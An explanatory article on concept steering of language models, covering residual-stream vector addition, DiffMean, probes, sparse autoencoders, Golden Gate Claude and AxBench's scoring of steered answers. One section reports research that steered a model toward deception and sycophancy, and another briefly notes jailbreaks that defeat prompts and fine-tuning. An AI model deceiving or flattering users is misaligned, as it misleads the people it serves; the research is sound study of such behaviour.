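# Concept steering failure modes: expressing the concept versus following the instruction

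## What it means to steer a language model toward a concept

Concept steering means making a language model bring a chosen topic, tone or feature into its answers. The person steering describes the concept in a few words, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "positive sentiments". They can ask for it in the prompt, train the model to produce it, or use activation steering, which changes the numbers the model computes while it writes. The user is asking the model for something else, so a steered answer should both express the concept and do what the user asked, but often it does only one of these.

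### Adding a vector to the residual stream

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the text so far. Those vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Both add to it, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues set out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026):

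vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It computes nothing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. An engineer with access to the model's internals can therefore add a vector by hand, and the later layers will process it along with everything else in the stream. In symbols:

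h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual-stream vector of one token at one chosen layer. The steering vector v has as many entries as h, and its direction represents the concept. The steering strength α is a single number, and the arrow means that the sum on the right replaces the old h. The model's weights do not change. With α = 0 the model behaves normally, and a negative α steers it away from the concept. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write that α is difficult to choose because the intended behaviour does not emerge if it is too small, and the model's performance breaks down if it is too large.

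*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a typical recent set-up. It adds the same vector, αv, at every token position at layer 40, which leaves half the network to process it. A run with α = 0 serves as the control.

Steering this way assumes that a direction can represent a concept. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis, and successful steering is part of the evidence for it.

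Suppose a user asks for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels while the model is being steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge. The request enters the model unchanged and doesn't mention the bridge. At the chosen layer, the program adds αv to the vector for each token in the request, and then to the vector for each new token in the answer. The later layers therefore receive vectors that resemble those produced by text about the bridge, so words related to the bridge become more likely at every step. Once one of these words appears in the answer, the model continues from text that includes it, which makes more of them likely.

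### Where the steering vector comes from

The simplest recipe is DiffMean, short for difference in means. Collect some texts that contain the concept and some that do not, run them all through the model, and record the residual-stream vectors at the chosen layer. With H⁺ for the vectors from texts with the concept and H⁻ for the rest:

v = (1/|H⁺|) Σ h⁺ − (1/|H⁻|) Σ h⁻

The first term is the average vector with the concept, and the second is the average without it. Subtracting them roughly cancels whatever the two groups share, such as ordinary grammar or the format of a chat reply, and leaves their average difference, which is ideally the concept. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compute v from 144 short examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, then scale it to length one so that α alone sets the size of the push. They trace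 the technique to 2016 work on steering image generators.

DiffMean picks up any consistent difference between the groups, wanted or not. If all the bridge texts happen to be travel writing, v will partly represent travel writing. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes the examples with the concept and the model under test writes those without it, so every vector may slightly reflect the difference in style between the two models. The choice of negatives also matters. Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish random texts that merely lack the concept from texts that express its opposite, which is obvious for politeness but not for a bridge. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes an automated pipeline in which a language model turns a written definition of the concept into P pairs of contrasting prompts and applies each pair to Q questions, giving P × Q differences at each layer. *Activation-Conditioned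 Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the direction also depends on which token positions supply the activations and how they are normalised.

A linear probe puts the same labelled texts to a different use. It is a small classifier that multiplies h by a learned vector w and squashes the result into a probability that the token comes from a text with the concept:

p = sigmoid(h · w)

Training adjusts w until p is close to 1 for tokens from texts with the concept and close to 0 for the others, and w then serves as the steering vector. But training optimises w to separate the two groups, and a cue that helps recognise a concept may have little influence on what the model writes next. Wu and colleagues found that probes and DiffMean detected concepts in text almost equally well, though DiffMean vectors were clearly better at steering.

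A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled texts. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature, each fᵢ measures how active that feature is on the current token, and b is a constant. Training penalises poor reconstruction and feature activity, so most fᵢ end up at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

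One way to steer with a feature is to use its direction as v. Templeton and colleagues use a slightly different method called clamping. At every token, they set the feature's activity to a fixed value, such as ten times the highest value they had seen in the SAE's training data, and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. The bridge feature is normally inactive in a text about pretzels, so clamping it there amounts to adding the same vector at every token.

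SAEs are appealing because they find concepts nobody thought to look for. But a person or, more often, another language model still has to describe each feature based on the texts that activate it. That description covers what the feature responds to, but not how the feature affects the model's output.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Prompt steering, the simplest method, puts a request for the concept before the user's instruction. For example, a request to mention a bridge might come before a request for a recipe. Wu and colleagues had a language model write this text for each concept, telling it to make responses mention the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context". Prompt steering is the main baseline for activation steering. In principle, it has an advantage because the model can read both the concept and the user's request, and so work out where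 in the answer the concept fits. A fixed vector gives the same push at every token, whether or not the concept fits there.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on example answers that contain the concept. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

The case for activation steering over prompting and fine-tuning rests mostly on convenience and transparency. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* notes that steering is lightweight, needs no gradient updates (no further training of the model), and ties the intervention to a direction that people can interpret. An operator can also raise or lower α between conversations, whereas a prompt has no such number and a fine-tuned model has its new habit built in. Wu and colleagues add that users can get around prompts and fine-tuning with jailbreaks (inputs designed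 to defeat a model's instructions or training), and that neither method is easy to interpret. However, adding a vector requires access to the model's internals, while anyone who can type can use a prompt.

### The double demand

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public use a heavily steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, which it presented in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). If a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels and described the result in a post also titled *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). The reply followed the format of a recipe, with an ingredient list and numbered steps, but the ingredients included a box of baked Golden Gate Bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater. The instructions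 near the end were to wipe away any fog and pour the chocolate over the bridge.

Anthropic said that no hidden prompt had told the model to role-play as a bridge and that no fine-tuning was involved. It called the intervention a "precise, surgical change", which is a fair description of the change to the model, one feature out of millions. The effect on the answers was much less precise. The recipe clearly expressed the concept, but nobody could have cooked from it. An answer that both expressed the concept and followed the instruction would be a working recipe that included the bridge without spoiling the dish, for example by using pretzel rods in orange-tinted chocolate as towers and cables.

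Steering is useful as a product feature only if the model expresses the concept and still follows the instruction. A company may want its assistant to sound warmer, or a teacher may want examples drawn from football, but neither can use an answer that ignores the question.

Researchers also steer models to test whether a feature they have found drives the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond reliably to some kind of text yet have no function, so they change the feature's value and observe the effect. One of their features was active on errors in computer code. When they clamped it to three times its maximum on code without a bug, the model produced an error message for a fault that did not exist. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output that correct code would have given. Another feature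 was active on functions that add numbers. When they clamped it high, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and described the function as returning a sum.

These experiments were meant to establish cause and effect, and the paper states explicitly that better steering was not the goal. Still, they are persuasive largely because steering changes only one thing about the answers, and the model still reads the code and replies in the right form. If steering had ruined the whole answer, a few stray words about addition would be weak evidence about what the feature does, because a large enough disturbance can have all sorts of effects. So the model needs to keep following the instruction as well as express the concept, at least for researchers to draw the sharper conclusions.

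Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature's activity outside the range they had observed in ordinary text to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas related features would normally be active together. The experiments show that the feature can drive behaviour, but they are less informative about how much it does so in normal use.

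### Why unrelated concepts make a hard test

In AxBench, the concept and the instruction are related only by chance. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from lists of SAE feature descriptions, which include "References to rental services and associated equipment" and various elements of C++ syntax. For each concept, they steered the model while it answered ten instructions drawn at random from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of user requests.

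The main argument for pairing a concept with an unrelated instruction is that the concept is unlikely to appear by chance. If a user asks what to see in San Francisco, an unsteered model will probably mention the Golden Gate Bridge anyway, so a mention under steering is weak evidence that the method works. A pretzel recipe almost never mentions a bridge, so if one appears under steering, the method almost certainly caused it. Unrelated pairs also make expressing the concept compete directly with following the instruction. Answers in AxBench are at most 128 tokens long, so a sentence about rental equipment usually leaves less room to answer the user's question.

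Hardly anyone wants C++ syntax in an answer about history. Much practical steering concerns tone or persona, which can change an answer without displacing its content, so a method that fails when the concept is unrelated to the instruction might still work well there. Scores on unrelated concepts are therefore better read as a stress test than as a forecast of everyday performance.

A model can express a concept while still following the instruction. In one published example, the instruction was to explain natural selection and the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, received the concept through a steering prompt. Its response began with admiration for how nature refines itself, like an artist chiselling at a sculpture, then explained how birds with better-suited beaks find more food and leave more offspring.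 The enjoyment comes through somewhat weakly, but the response explains natural selection correctly.

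## Three ways a steered answer goes wrong

A steered answer can fail in three ways. The concept can be missing, so that the model answers as if it had not been steered. The model can ignore the instruction and write readable text that doesn't address the request, usually because the concept dominates the output. Or the text can be too broken to read as an answer to any question, such as one word repeated until the token limit.

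| | Concept present? | Request answered? | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing concept | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ignored instruction | Usually | No | Yes |
| Broken text | Sometimes | Rarely | No |

These failures can overlap, since gibberish rarely answers the question and may not express the concept either. It makes sense to check readability first, because there is little point in asking whether garbled text addresses a request. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) follow a similar rule in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* They had a language model label 1.4 million steered answers as under-steered, successful or over-steered, and told it to count gibberish as over-steered. On a sample of 600 answers, its labels closely matched those of human annotators (Cohen's κ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), so people can tell these broad categories apart fairly reliably.

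The over-steered label also covers fluent answers that have nothing to do with the question. Grouping them with repetitive answers is convenient for choosing a steering strength, because both suggest that α is too high. But they are different problems for anyone using the model, because a simple program can catch a word repeated fifty times, while a fluent page on the wrong subject looks normal until somebody compares it with the request.

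Steering can do harm outside these three categories. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also tests steered models on factual knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

### Four answers to one request

AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, ends with sample outputs that all respond to a request to explain natural selection and are steered toward the concept of positive sentiments. An LLM judge (a language model that grades answers against written criteria) gives each output three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for the presence of the concept, the output's relation to the instruction, and fluency.

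One answer, steered at a factor of 0.2 (the multiplier that AxBench varies to set steering strength), is a clear case of a missing concept. It discusses natural selection and is rated 0 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. The 1 for fluency does not mean the text is broken. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) had both people and an LLM judge grade 296 answers on scales based on AxBench's. The LLM judge gave 175 of them a 1 for fluency, while people gave 228 of them the full 2.

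At a factor of 1.2, the answer is still fluent but irrelevant to the request, so the failure is an ignored instruction. The printed ratings are 0, 2 and 1, the same as for the answer at 0.2, and they don't fit the text. A 2 for the instruction means that the answer is clearly and directly related to it, and this one isn't. Wu and colleagues probably copied the ratings from one example to the other by mistake. The text still illustrates the failure well, but the ratings aren't evidence of how the judge treats such answers.

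The gibberish in the set comes from a supervised steering vector. Researchers train this kind of vector directly on example answers that contain the concept, instead of computing it from average activations.

The remaining answer, which compares nature to an artist, comes from prompt steering. It is the only one of the four that both explains natural selection and expresses some of the concept.

### Broken text, and concepts that resemble it

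Most flawed answers are still readable, so the category needs a threshold. The fluency criteria in *MAxBench* (2026), a later benchmark, set an unusually specific one. An answer loses one of two points for a single malformed word, a stray symbol or a brief switch of language. It scores 0 if it has several gibberish tokens in a row, if repetition becomes pathological, or if about a third of it is garbled or disconnected.

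Text can be broken even when each sentence is grammatical. Xenos and colleagues screened their human raters with an answer that repeated the same sentence three times, and excluded anyone who did not give it 0 for fluency. For their tests on emotions and personality, they gave the LLM judge a sample beginning "the the market was was going to buy the buy things" and set its fluency at 15 out of 100. They also told the judge that an off-topic or exaggerated passage can be perfectly fluent, so a low fluency score indicates broken text rather than an ignored instruction.

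An answer cut off mid-sentence by the token limit is not broken. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) makes this explicit in its rewrite of AxBench's grading criteria.

For some concepts, successful steering is hard to tell apart from broken output. An answer full of commas could come from steering toward the comma or from a model that has broken down and keeps repeating one token. Xenos and colleagues left punctuation and function words out of their human study because they considered successful steering toward them indistinguishable from degraded text. Lists cause a milder version of the problem. *MAxBench* gives 0 to an answer that lists three or more countries, animals or weekdays without normal sentence structure, but a vector for geography might produce such a list.

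Fan and colleagues included surface features among their concepts. In their illustration, the user asks what machine learning is and the concept is emojis. The under-steered answer is a plain sentence, the successful one is the same sentence with a few emojis, and the over-steered one is a long row of emojis and little else. The over-steered answer is the worst even though it has the most emojis, and the successful one works because it still answers the question.

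That test works for emojis because an ordinary sentence can include a few. It works less well for "response with no punctuation", another concept on their list, because even a good answer is harder to read without punctuation. A judge of fluency would probably mark the answer down for the missing punctuation, even though the steering was meant to remove it.

Surface features also had the lowest success rates in all six combinations of model and steering method that Fan and colleagues tried. With DiffMean on the small open model Gemma-2-2B, success rates over the tested range of strengths were about 12% for surface features, 30% for habits such as asking a clarifying question, and 27% for personas and topics. Part of the gap may come from the choice of concepts, because the surface features include "exactly 3 bullet points", which Fan and colleagues describe as seemingly impossible to steer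 toward.

### On the topic but not on the task

Another of AxBench's sample answers, steered with an SAE feature, treats natural selection as a successful event. The answer mentions what the user asked about, and calling it a success is somewhat positive. Under AxBench's criteria, the judge should consider only how closely the answer's topic relates to the instruction, regardless of coherence or informativeness, so the answer deserves some credit. But the user wanted an explanation and didn't get one, so it is better to count this as an ignored instruction.

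The Golden Gate pretzel recipe, which nobody could have cooked from, is a similar case. Xenos and colleagues use a stricter definition for their emotion and personality tests, which requires an answer to match the task in format, topic and intent. The recipe would pass on format and arguably on topic, but fail on intent.

A strict definition carries the opposite risk, that the judge will treat expressing the concept as a departure from the task. Xenos and colleagues guard against this by telling the judge that expressing the target emotion, however strongly, is not drift. One of their tasks is to write a short story about someone going grocery shopping. The shopper can be terrified, and the answer drifts only if the story abandons the shopping.

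A steered answer can also change topic partway through. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that start writing about the steered topic and then return to the request. One of its judges rates this recovery from 0 to 10, counting gradual shifts as well as explicit restarts. The researchers inspected the judge's mistakes by hand and found that it had counted answers as recoveries when they were never off-topic, were written entirely in another language, or stayed mildly contaminated throughout. They therefore used this judge only for exploration.

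If the model eventually gives the explanation, it has followed the instruction, though it has wasted some of the reader's time. AxBench's answers are short, so a model that recovers slowly may never reach the explanation.

### Faint concepts and concepts that were already there

In the prompted answer about natural selection, much of the positive sentiment comes from the metaphor of the artist. This metaphor can reasonably count as expressing the concept, because admiring language is one form that positive sentiment takes. If the concept had been sculpture, the same metaphor would have been a passing mention in an answer about something else. The concept would still have been present, but AxBench's scale has a middle grade for concepts that appear only minimally or awkwardly.

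People find this boundary harder to judge than the others. When more than one person rated the same answer in the study by Xenos and colleagues, their grades were identical 71% of the time for fluency, 67% for relation to the instruction, and only 55% for the concept. Part of the difficulty was the wording of AxBench's top grade, which requires "stronger and more natural integration" of the concept. Raters tended to penalise a concept that seemed out of place, so Xenos and colleagues had to explain that "natural" refers to how well the concept fits into the sentences. Whether it suits the request doesn't matter, because steering in this benchmark is supposed to insert concepts where they don't belong.

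Other requests tend to bring up the concept without any steering. For example, an answer about sights in San Francisco is likely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Fan and colleagues first ran every request without steering and dropped the concept-request pairs whose answers the judge labelled a success. One such pair combined a formal, academic tone with a request for a summary of an academic paper.

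AxBench's random pairing makes such coincidences uncommon, but they still happen. Xenos and colleagues found that three unsteered models averaged between 0.15 and 0.17 out of 2 on the benchmark's combined score. That score is zero for any answer without the concept, so the judge must have scored some unsteered answers as containing it. A raw count of answers containing the concept therefore slightly overstates the effect of steering.

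### When the concept contradicts the request

Sometimes no answer can meet both demands. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes a model that was asked about the capital of China under contradictory word limits. The system message (standing instructions from whoever runs the model) asked for fewer than five words, and the user asked for at least thirty. At steering strengths of 2 and 5, the model wrote long, fluent paragraphs about Beijing, as the user wanted. At 8 it produced a generic statement with no real information, and at 10 the output was incoherent. Because the word count collapsed along with the grammar, a program that only counted words could have scored the breakdown as progress toward the shorter limit.

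*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives a less extreme example, in which the system message requires a response that begins with "Hello" but the user wants "Greetings". The steered model began with "Hello", but the rest of the answer was noticeably shorter and opened with "I can't engage in conversation" before providing some content anyway. Another steered answer passed the automatic format check even though its meaning was distorted.

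It would be unfair to call either conflict an ignored instruction merely because the steered concept overrode the user's limit or greeting. The label is informative only if an answer could have satisfied both demands, and the practical way to find out is to try to write one. Some demands only appear to conflict. A letter of condolence can express positive sentiments, for example, if it is full of happy memories. When two demands really do exclude each other, an evaluator has to decide beforehand which should take priority, or leave the pair out.

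### Fifty behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, looked for these problems across a much wider range of targets than topics alone. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, toward 50 behaviours of five kinds:

- personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism
- misalignment behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear)
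- persona archetypes, such as pirates and vegan advocates
- public figures, such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing
- style cues, such as capital letters and double spacing

For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts designed to elicit it and five designed to elicit its opposite or a neutral reply, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. From these they computed a DiffMean vector at layer 15. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait, how relevant they were to the question, and how coherent they were. For comparison, Bas and Novak also told Llama and a GPT-4 model which persona to adopt, then asked the question.

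With steering, relevance averaged 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88 for prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steered models frequently lose track of the question and switch entirely to the steered behaviour, which would mean ignoring the instruction. The averages alone can't establish this. Coherence fell about as much as relevance, and a judge is likely to find an incoherent answer irrelevant too, so some of the lost relevance is probably due to broken text. Separating ignored instructions from broken text would require both the relevance and coherence grades for each answer.

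The averages may also understate the performance of a well-tuned set-up. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20, and relevance and coherence approached zero at the top of that range. They describe the averages as covering all trials. If those trials include the strongest settings, the averages are a poor guide to performance at the best setting. The experiments also cover only one steered model and one layer.

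How well the trait itself came through depended on the kind of behaviour. These are the average trait scores for the four kinds with reported averages:

| Kind of behaviour | Steered Llama | Prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style cues varied a lot. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters. Bas and Novak's explanation is that adding a vector can shift a general disposition but does not retrieve the specific knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie. This is plausible, but the ranking of concept types differs between their two analyses. In their analysis of how trait scores change with steering strength, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits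 and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner. Public figures did worst in both analyses, which makes that the most reliable of these findings.

An answer can score high on a trait and still be irrelevant or incoherent. In all five categories, including personality traits, relevance and coherence declined as steering strength increased. Trait scores usually rose at first and then fell, so a model steered too strongly can fail both to express the concept and to answer the question.

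## How AxBench scores a steered answer

AxBench measures these failures. Before Wu and colleagues released it in January 2025, researchers had no shared test for comparing steering methods directly. AxBench runs every method on the same models, concepts and kinds of request. Researchers were still using the procedure in 2026, often with changes, so its details affect much of the evidence on steering.

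### Concepts and training examples

AxBench uses the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues steered the smaller model at layers 10 and 20 and the larger one at layers 20 and 31. For each of these four settings, they took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features at that layer.

Each layer has its own SAE and therefore its own list of concepts, so comparing two layers of one model also means comparing two lists. Prompting scores help show whether one list is harder than the other, because a prompt doesn't act at any particular layer. These scores differ between the two lists by 0.033 for the smaller model and 0.003 for the larger one, on a scale from 0 to 2. The lists seem about equally hard, at least for prompting, so a large difference between layers under activation steering probably comes from the layer.

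Half of the 144 training examples contain the concept. To produce them, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini an instruction and asked for a response that includes elements related to the concept. They asked it to avoid copying words from the concept's description and to relate the response to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". Generating the data costs less than one US cent per concept, according to their code page.

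*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, includes two of these examples. The first pairs an instruction to list minor houses from the fantasy series *A Song of Ice and Fire* with the concept of online gambling and casinos. The training answer compares House Martell to a slot machine with unexpected payouts and House Tyrell to chips on a roulette table. The second pairs a question about what a fixed asset is in finance with the concept of biochemical compounds and their effects. The answer compares a fixed asset to a protein structure and the asset's role in a business to the work of enzymes.

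Both answers bring in the concept through similes and stay roughly on the subject, but they aren't very useful. Only three of the four houses in the first answer are among the great houses of the series, and the unsteered answer printed beside it makes the same kind of mistake. The second answer never plainly says that a fixed asset is something a company owns and uses over a long period. A method that learned to imitate these examples perfectly would still give answers like these, so the training data already contains a compromise between expressing the concept and following the instruction.

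The training instructions also differ from the test instructions for some concepts. AxBench sorts concepts into text, code and mathematics, and draws training instructions from public datasets of the matching kind, such as GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, for mathematics. The test instructions come from Alpaca-Eval for every concept. In the follow-up paper, Wu and colleagues found that scores differed significantly among the three kinds of concept, and suspected that this mismatch was a cause. The mismatch would put trained methods at a disadvantage against prompting, which uses no training data. For their later experiments on larger models, they drew the training instructions from the text pool instead.

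### Choosing the strength

The best steering strength varies from concept to concept, and a fixed α would mean different things for different vectors. AxBench therefore splits the strength into two parts:

α = steering factor × typical maximum activation

The second term reflects how active the concept's direction becomes on text that strongly expresses the concept. A factor of 1 therefore adds about as much of that direction as such text produces naturally. Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors, from 0.2 to 5.

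AxBench uses five of each concept's ten Alpaca-Eval instructions to choose the steering factor with the highest mean overall score, and the other five to test it. Suppose the answers to the first five instructions score 0, 0, 1.5, 0 and 1.5 at a factor of 0.6, for a mean of 0.6. At a factor of 1, they score 1.2, 1.5, 0, 1.2 and 0, for a mean of 0.78. If no other factor has a higher mean, AxBench uses a factor of 1 for that concept, and only the answers to the other five instructions count toward the published result.

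This split matters because the highest of 14 noisy averages is usually high partly by luck. Reporting that average would overstate the method's performance, and testing on new instructions removes this bias. But five answers are still too few to choose the factor reliably. Changing one grade from 0 to 1 can move the mean by 0.3, easily enough to change which of two neighbouring factors scores higher. The chosen factor will often be reasonable but not the best, which lowers activation steering's scores somewhat. Prompting is unaffected because it has no factor to choose.

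Later researchers have used more data for this step. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, generated 20 answers for each SAE feature at each strength. They repeatedly split the answers into groups, chose the strength on some groups and scored it on the rest, then averaged the results to reduce the variance.

Even if the factor is chosen perfectly, the score covers only one strength per concept. Yang and colleagues instead compare methods across a range of strengths.

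The limit of 128 tokens per answer affects the scores too. In the follow-up paper, Wu and colleagues prompted models of several sizes to produce steered answers of different lengths, and found that almost every model scored higher when it could write more. The average score peaked at a limit of 768 tokens, so they used that limit for larger models and kept 128 for the two Gemma-2 models to stay comparable with the original results. A longer answer has more room to both express the concept and follow the instruction, but they also suspected that the judge gives answers higher scores just for being longer. AxBench scores from runs with different token limits are therefore not directly comparable.

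### The three judge prompts

GPT-4o-mini grades each answer three times, using a different prompt each time. Each prompt contains written criteria for grades of 0, 1 and 2, but no worked examples, and gives the judge only some of the relevant text:

| Grade | What the judge sees | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept score | Concept and answer | Concept absent | Somewhat present, but minimal or awkward | More fully and naturally incorporated |
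| Instruct score | Instruction and answer | Unrelated to the instruction | Minimally or indirectly related | Clearly and directly related |
| Fluency score | Answer only | Unnatural, such as incomprehensible or repetitive text | Understandable, with noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | Fluent and almost perfect |

Wu and colleagues used separate judges because a single judge tended not to penalize a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. An unsteered model usually follows instructions well, so such a judge would give high scores to a steering method that had almost no effect.

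AxBench uses separate prompts to judge the concept and the instruction, so a good answer to the user's question can't hide a missing concept. The concept judge's prompt omits the user's question, so the judge has no basis for marking down a casino metaphor because it appears in a list of fictional families. It also can't discount a concept that the request would have brought up anyway. The instruction judge's prompt omits the concept. If an answer about fixed assets keeps returning to enzymes, this judge decides only whether the topic is related to the question.

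No judge is given the concept, the instruction and the answer together, so none assesses whether the concept was added in a way that still serves the user. The Golden Gate pretzel recipe would probably score well. With grades of 2 for the concept and fluency, its overall score would be 1.5 or 2, depending on how the judge rates the relevance of bridge bricks and seawater to the instruction.

### Combining the grades

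The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. With C for the concept score, I for the instruct score and F for the fluency score, *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which uses the same procedure for a newer steering method, gives the formula as:

overall score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that expresses the concept only faintly but gets full marks for instruction and fluency has grades (1, 2, 2). Its overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If the answer is also only loosely related to the instruction, the grades are (1, 1, 2) and the overall score is 3/(1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2.

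For grades of (0, 2, 2), the formula would divide by zero. As C approaches zero, 1/C grows without limit and the overall score shrinks toward zero, so the natural convention is to set the score to 0. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) states this rule for a version with only two grades, concept and fluency. The model in that study continues neutral opening phrases instead of answering requests, so it has no instruction to follow.

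An ordinary average would treat these cases quite differently:

| Grades (concept, instruction, fluency) | Ordinary average | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| (1, 2, 2) | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| (0, 2, 2) | 1.33 | 0.0 |

An ordinary average would give the same score to a fluent answer that follows the instruction but lacks the concept and to one that partly follows the instruction and partly expresses the concept. The harmonic mean gives the first answer 0 and the second 1.2. This suits the benchmark's purpose, because a model that ignores the steering should not earn credit for answering well.

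Apart from the order of the grades, these are all the possible cases, since any answer with a zero scores 0. The overall score can therefore only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. When the other two grades are 2, raising the concept score from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 to the overall score, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.5. The metric mostly measures whether an answer avoids a zero on all three grades, and secondarily how high those grades are.

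Different failures can also produce the same overall score of 0. A missing concept might give (0, 2, 2), an ignored instruction (2, 0, 2) and broken text (1, 0, 0). A researcher has to look at the separate grades to tell them apart.

However, averages of the separate grades don't show whether a method expresses the concept and follows the instruction in the same answer. Suppose a method produces two answers, one graded (0, 2, 2) and the other (2, 0, 2). The first misses the concept and the second ignores the instruction, so both score 0 overall, and the method's mean overall score is 0. But its average grades are (1, 1, 2), and putting those into the formula gives 1.2. That could suggest that the method usually expresses the concept a little while roughly following the instruction, when neither answer did both.

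Taking the harmonic mean of the average grades can overstate the overall score but never understate it. A table of average concept, instruct and fluency scores therefore gives only an upper limit on the overall score. The limit is furthest above the actual score for the methods that matter most here, which miss the concept in some answers and ignore the instruction in others. AxBench avoids this problem by combining the grades for each answer before averaging across answers.

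*MAxBench* keeps AxBench's three grades, adds a fourth for diversity, and takes the harmonic mean of all four. The diversity grade measures how much of a concept's range the steering can bring out. A method that made every answer about geography mention the same country might do well on AxBench but would lose points on MAxBench.

### How the prompting baseline works

In AxBench, a language model writes a separate prompt for each concept and can include examples if they are useful. Jørgensen and Hansen follow the same procedure, using GPT-4o-mini to write the prompts. Their example prompt begins with an instruction that the model must always incorporate baseball into its responses and ends with the user's instruction to write a poem.

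The prompting baseline depends heavily on the request to mention the concept even when it doesn't answer the question. Without that request, a model trained to be helpful may leave casinos out of an answer about fixed assets, and a zero for the concept makes the overall score zero. Mentioning an irrelevant concept may hurt the answer in ordinary use, but the benchmark rewards it. Methods that learn from the training examples get similar latitude, because GPT-4o-mini was allowed to sacrifice some coherence when writing them.

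The comparison is uneven in other ways, some of which favour prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the baseline can seem unfair because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions but not to cope with an extra vector in the residual stream. That is a good reason not to treat the scores as a measure of how well a vector represents a concept. It is a weaker objection when choosing which method to use, because a user can take advantage of instruction training without extra effort.

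AxBench tries only one prompt wording per concept, whereas for activation steering it tries 14 factors and keeps the best. Prompting also does not directly use the 144 training examples.

AxBench's elaborate prompts may not matter much. Xenos and colleagues used a short instruction like "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses". It scored 1.03 on Gemma-2-9B, close to the 1.07 that the longer prompts scored in AxBench. They used a different judge and a subset of the concepts, so the similarity is only suggestive, but it makes it less likely that prompting did well in AxBench because the prompts were unusually clever.

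### The original results

These are the mean overall scores that Wu and colleagues reported across the four settings. The last column follows from the scoring rule. An answer without a zero scores between 1 and 2, so the share of such answers must lie between half the mean and the mean.

| Method | How it brings in the concept | Mean overall score | Answers with no zero grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text before the instruction | 0.894 | 45–89% |
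| LoReFT | Small trained matrices that edit activations | 0.741 | 37–74% |
| LoRA | Small trained matrices added to the weights | 0.615 | 31–62% |
| ReFT-r1 | One trained direction | 0.543 | 27–54% |
| DiffMean | Difference between two averages | 0.239 | 12–24% |
| SAE | The feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.165 | 8–17% |
| Supervised steering vector | One directly trained vector | 0.026 | 1–3% |

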